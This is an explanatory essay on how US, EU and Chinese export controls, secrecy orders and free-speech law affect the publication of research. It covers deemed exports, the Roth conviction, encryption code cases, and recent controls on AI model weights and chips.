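Two sets of American export rules matter to researchers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology that have civilian uses but could also threaten security. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. Both also control the information needed to develop or produce a listed item, which can include an unpublished method.

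Information can count as an export without leaving the country. If a researcher in Ohio explains controlled technology to a Chinese student in the same laboratory, the law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export. Letting the student look at the equipment can be enough. *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from the university association COGR, quotes the EAR as covering "visual inspection by foreign nationals" as well as conversation. Permanent residents are exempt, but many doctoral students don't have that status.

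Whether technology covered by the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Many unpublished methods are not on the control list, and a researcher can share them with most foreign colleagues without a licence. But deliberately violating either set of rules can now lead to up to 20 years in prison, whereas breaking a contract usually costs only money.

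### Why most university research is exempt

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not apply to published information, which means information that the public can get and freely pass on. Sending a manuscript to a foreign journal is also exempt if the author wants the journal to publish it. An American scientist would therefore not normally need the kind of licence the Dutch government demanded from Ron Fouchier for his bird flu paper.

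A second exemption, the fundamental research exclusion, protects research before publication. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* applies it to research in science, engineering and mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. The researchers must not have "accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". If they intend to publish their results, they can discuss them with foreign students while the work is under way. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the exclusion still applies if journals later reject the paper.

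The policy behind this exclusion dates from 1985, when President Reagan signed the directive NSDD-189. It directed the government to classify federally funded fundamental research if national security required control, and otherwise to leave the results unrestricted. Except for nuclear weapons information, the government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or commissioned, so it has little power to classify the results of a privately funded group.

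The exclusion covers the results of research but not everything used to produce them. If a company lends a laboratory controlled technology for an experiment, the technology remains controlled even if the laboratory publishes its findings. The exclusion is also narrower under ITAR than under the EAR. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* explains that the ITAR version applies only to accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, while the EAR version can also cover research elsewhere, such as in a company.

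Publication does not exempt everything from the EAR, either. Some published encryption software stays under the regulations, as do certain files for making guns, under a 2020 amendment printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2024). The amendment covers files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to produce a firearm's frame. An article explaining how to make the frame would normally be exempt. Both exceptions apply to things a machine can use directly and do not cover published descriptions of the method.

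### How a promise of secrecy removes the exemption

Under the BIS rule, researchers count as intending to publish their results only if they are free to do so "without restriction". A sponsor may check that a draft doesn't endanger a patent, as long as this delays publication only temporarily. It may also check that the draft doesn't accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. But researchers who give the sponsor a veto over the paper lose the exclusion. University research also loses the exclusion under the ITAR definition, which Stony Brook University reproduces for its staff, if the researchers accept other restrictions on publication.

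Suppose a company funds the safety group and insists on approving its papers. That condition would make the group's unpublished results subject to the EAR, even though no official had asked for secrecy. If the technology were on the control list, a foreign member of the group might then need a licence to hear about the group's own work. The sponsor could enforce the contract only by suing, but violating the EAR can lead to prison.

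Other promises can also bring research under export controls. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its staff that the fundamental research exclusion does not cover projects that limit team members by citizenship. The University of California warns that a project may need an export licence if it involves a confidentiality agreement covering controlled information, even if it is otherwise fundamental research.

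A group can also bring its work under the rules without making an agreement with anyone. BIS says that technology becomes subject to the EAR once a researcher or institution decides to keep it restricted or proprietary. If the safety group published its training method but kept the best settings as a trade secret, the settings could be subject to control, but the published method would not be. Results qualify for the exclusion again once all restrictions on publishing them have expired or been removed, so an embargo with an end date is less of a problem than a permanent veto.

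Use restrictions are less likely to cause trouble because they don't stop anyone from publishing. Open RAIL-M requires people who pass on a model to pass on its terms too, which could be seen as restricting distribution, but the GPL has a similar requirement, and exporters routinely treat publicly posted open-source software as published. A scheme like the one IBBIS runs for sensitive biological data would be harder to defend as publication, because a committee decides who gets the material. Researchers who control access most carefully may therefore have the weakest claim to be exempt from government control.

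### The conviction of John Roth

John Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing research data. In 2004 the US Air Force hired a small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, to develop devices that would use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the flight of military drones. Roth was a consultant on the project. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011), he signed a subcontract acknowledging that the project's second phase was subject to export controls. The contracts also barred foreign nationals from the work.

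Roth nevertheless wanted help from Xin Dai, a Chinese doctoral student. The company at first arranged for Dai to work separately from the controlled data, but Dai later got access to the project's weekly reports. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to equipment built for the tests. The university's export control officer told Roth that the data was controlled and he could not take any of it abroad. In May 2006 Roth flew to China to give lectures, carrying one report on paper and others on a flash drive. Nobody opened the electronic files there, but he had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account.

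In 2008 a jury convicted Roth on all 17 counts, and he later received a four-year sentence. Air Force OSI's *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* describes the conviction as the first for a deemed export.

Roth had told the university's officer that the subject of the research was already in the public domain, and he had published a paper on how plasma devices affect the flow of air. But the charges concerned the project's unpublished data, a research proposal and a piece of test equipment, none of which that paper had disclosed. Having published the general method did not free Roth to share the Air Force project's findings about applying it to a drone.

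Roth argued on appeal that the data was not military because the project would first test the devices on a commercially available aircraft. The Sixth Circuit disagreed and held that the controls cover every stage of a project whose final aim is a military drone. It also held that prosecutors had to prove only that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew the data was on the government's munitions list.

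The case is less alarming for ordinary academics than it may sound, because Roth had signed a contract that mentioned export controls and had ignored a direct warning. A scientist who honestly believed that a project was exempt would have a defence to the criminal charge, but the government can impose civil penalties without proving intent.

### The European exemptions

The European Union's *Dual-Use Regulation* (2021) also exempts information in the public domain, "basic scientific research" and the minimum information needed for a patent application. Information is in the public domain if it is available without restrictions on sharing it further. Copyright does not count as such a restriction, so an ordinary journal article qualifies.

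The European research exemption is narrower than the American one, which depends on whether the researchers are free to publish. The European exemption covers work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". The safety group's method has an obvious practical aim, so the work might not qualify even if the group plans to publish everything.

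This would matter only if the method were on the EU's control list or a member state required a licence because of its likely military use. The public domain exemption would apply once the paper was published, but it is less help to an author who has yet to send the manuscript to a journal outside the EU, which was Fouchier's situation.

### Encryption code as speech

In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech also limits export controls. The most important cases come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon.

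Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and wrote it as source code. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish. After he sued in 1995, the department conceded that the paper needed no licence but still required one for the code.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring government permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. The judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and that scientists had no prompt way to challenge a refusal in court. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that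 a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never happened, so the decision is not a binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more lasting ruling. The Commerce Department had told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but needed a licence to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not decide whether the licence requirement was lawful, since code also makes computers perform tasks, and the government may have good reasons to regulate that function. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the relaxed rules.

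Exporters could get around the distinction between print and electronic files. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, exported its source code as printed books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and turned them back into a working program. This took considerable effort, but no American law forbade exporting the books.

These decisions would help the safety group if the government tried to stop it from publishing its paper or training scripts, but they would help less with the weights of its trained model. People can read a training script to learn how somebody solved a problem, but hardly anyone reads billions of numbers that way, so a court could decide that a file of weights is closer to a machine than to an explanation.

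### The hydrogen bomb article

The US government has occasionally tried to stop publication. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out.

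In March, Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary injunction in *United States v. Progressive*. He accepted that the article would not give anyone a complete recipe for a bomb, but thought it might save another country some time. He wrote that a mistaken ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

The injunction bound the magazine, but other people could still look for the same facts. One researcher found secret weapons reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, where the government had put them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, described similar ideas in a letter to a senator, which a Madison newspaper printed on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

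The lawsuit delayed the article by about six months, but it may have been counterproductive because it drew attention to the subject and suggested to readers that Morland's account was close to correct. The government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled, so it is still unclear whether it can lawfully use the Atomic Energy Act to silence someone who never had access to secret documents. The case is a poor model for AI, since Congress has not passed a law that makes powerful training methods secret from the moment somebody thinks of them.

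### Secrecy orders on inventions

American law gives the government more direct power over inventors who apply for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act (1951), the Patent Office shows potentially sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publishing the invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep it secret and must withhold the patent. The order lasts a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who breaks it may lose the right to a patent and spend up to two years in prison.

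A secrecy order can cover an invention that the government neither funded nor owns. The inventor can ask for compensation, but may find it hard to prove what a secret invention would have earned. If the invention was made in the United States, the inventor needs permission to apply for a patent abroad until six months after filing a US application, so inventors cannot avoid an order by going straight to a foreign patent office.

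Academics sometimes receive secrecy orders. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one after applying to patent an encryption device. The order prevented him from discussing his work with colleagues. The university protested publicly, which few inventors' employers have been willing to do, and the government lifted the order within about two months.

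The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that collects the Patent Office's figures, reported about 6,000 secrecy orders in force in 2022. Most were renewed from earlier years.

Secrecy orders do not normally affect a researcher who publishes without applying for a patent. A patent would let someone who wants to restrict a dangerous method forbid harmful uses, but applying for one also gives the government a chance to take control of the invention, possibly for a military use that the inventor wanted to prevent.

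### What wartime secrecy did to later invention

The best evidence on secrecy orders comes from the Second World War. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,000 patent applications that the American government ordered inventors to keep secret. Many concerned radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The orders stopped the patent office from granting the patents and barred inventors from disclosing their inventions or applying abroad.

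The government lifted nearly all the orders at once when the war ended, so how long an invention stayed secret depended partly on when the inventor had applied for a patent, not just on how important the invention was. Gross compared companies' patenting before and after the war in fields where they had received orders and in fields where they had not. He also looked at whether companies brought the secret inventions to market and whether later inventors built on them.

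The secrecy orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. But companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the war. Secrecy also made it harder for companies to sell products based on the inventions, and reduced later work that built on them.

The inventions that became secret in Gross's study were not a random sample, because officials picked fields that mattered to the war. Demand for some of those technologies fell when the war ended, which might explain part of the change. Comparing the same company across different fields reduces this problem but does not remove it.

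Wartime conditions also made secrecy easier, because scientists in enemy countries had little contact with American inventors and many Americans had patriotic reasons to obey secrecy orders. A secrecy order on an AI training method today would not bind a laboratory in another country working on the same idea. The harm to later research could be similar, though, since engineers can't build on a method they have never heard of.

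### American controls on AI

The United States first tried to control model weights in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule. For exports to many countries, the rule would have required a licence for the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted weights that developers had published for anyone to download, even those of similarly powerful models.

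In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it in November 2026 and noted that the government had never enforced it.

The replacement focuses on computing power. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November and also requires licences for chips going to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers will divert the chips.

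Export controls on chips could limit the use of a published method without restricting the paper. A Chinese company can read how to train a powerful model, but it still needs enough chips to train one. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power explained most of the performance of leading models up to early 2025, which supports controlling chips instead of ideas. The controls would do much less to prevent the use of a method that needs little computing power.

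In June 2026 the government also used export controls against two specific models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an order on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer to make sure it complied. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

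Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards in Fable 5, but considered the weakness narrow and said that other public models could do the same things. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

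The order took effect almost immediately because both models ran under Anthropic's control. But this speed meant that American customers whom the order did not cover lost access too.

### China's draft list

China is considering controls that would apply more directly to AI methods. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The draft does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

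The proposal would ban some exports and require a licence for others. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the banned technologies would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The commerce ministry said it also wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI systems writing and modifying malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Beijing is therefore more concerned about foreigners acquiring the technology than about them using it, whereas the American order against Anthropic cut off use.

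Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and as far as is known, China had not adopted a final list by early December. In the meantime, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. When they register, they must tell the ministry who will receive the technology and what it is for.

The exemption for public technology protects people who use a method after publication, but it may not protect the first person to publish it. AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that a developer would still need permission to release a listed technology for the first time. Two large AI developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, seem to have taken the registration requirement seriously. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to state television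 announced that both had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. It is less clear whether a Chinese scientist would have to register before sending a paper about a listed method to a foreign journal.
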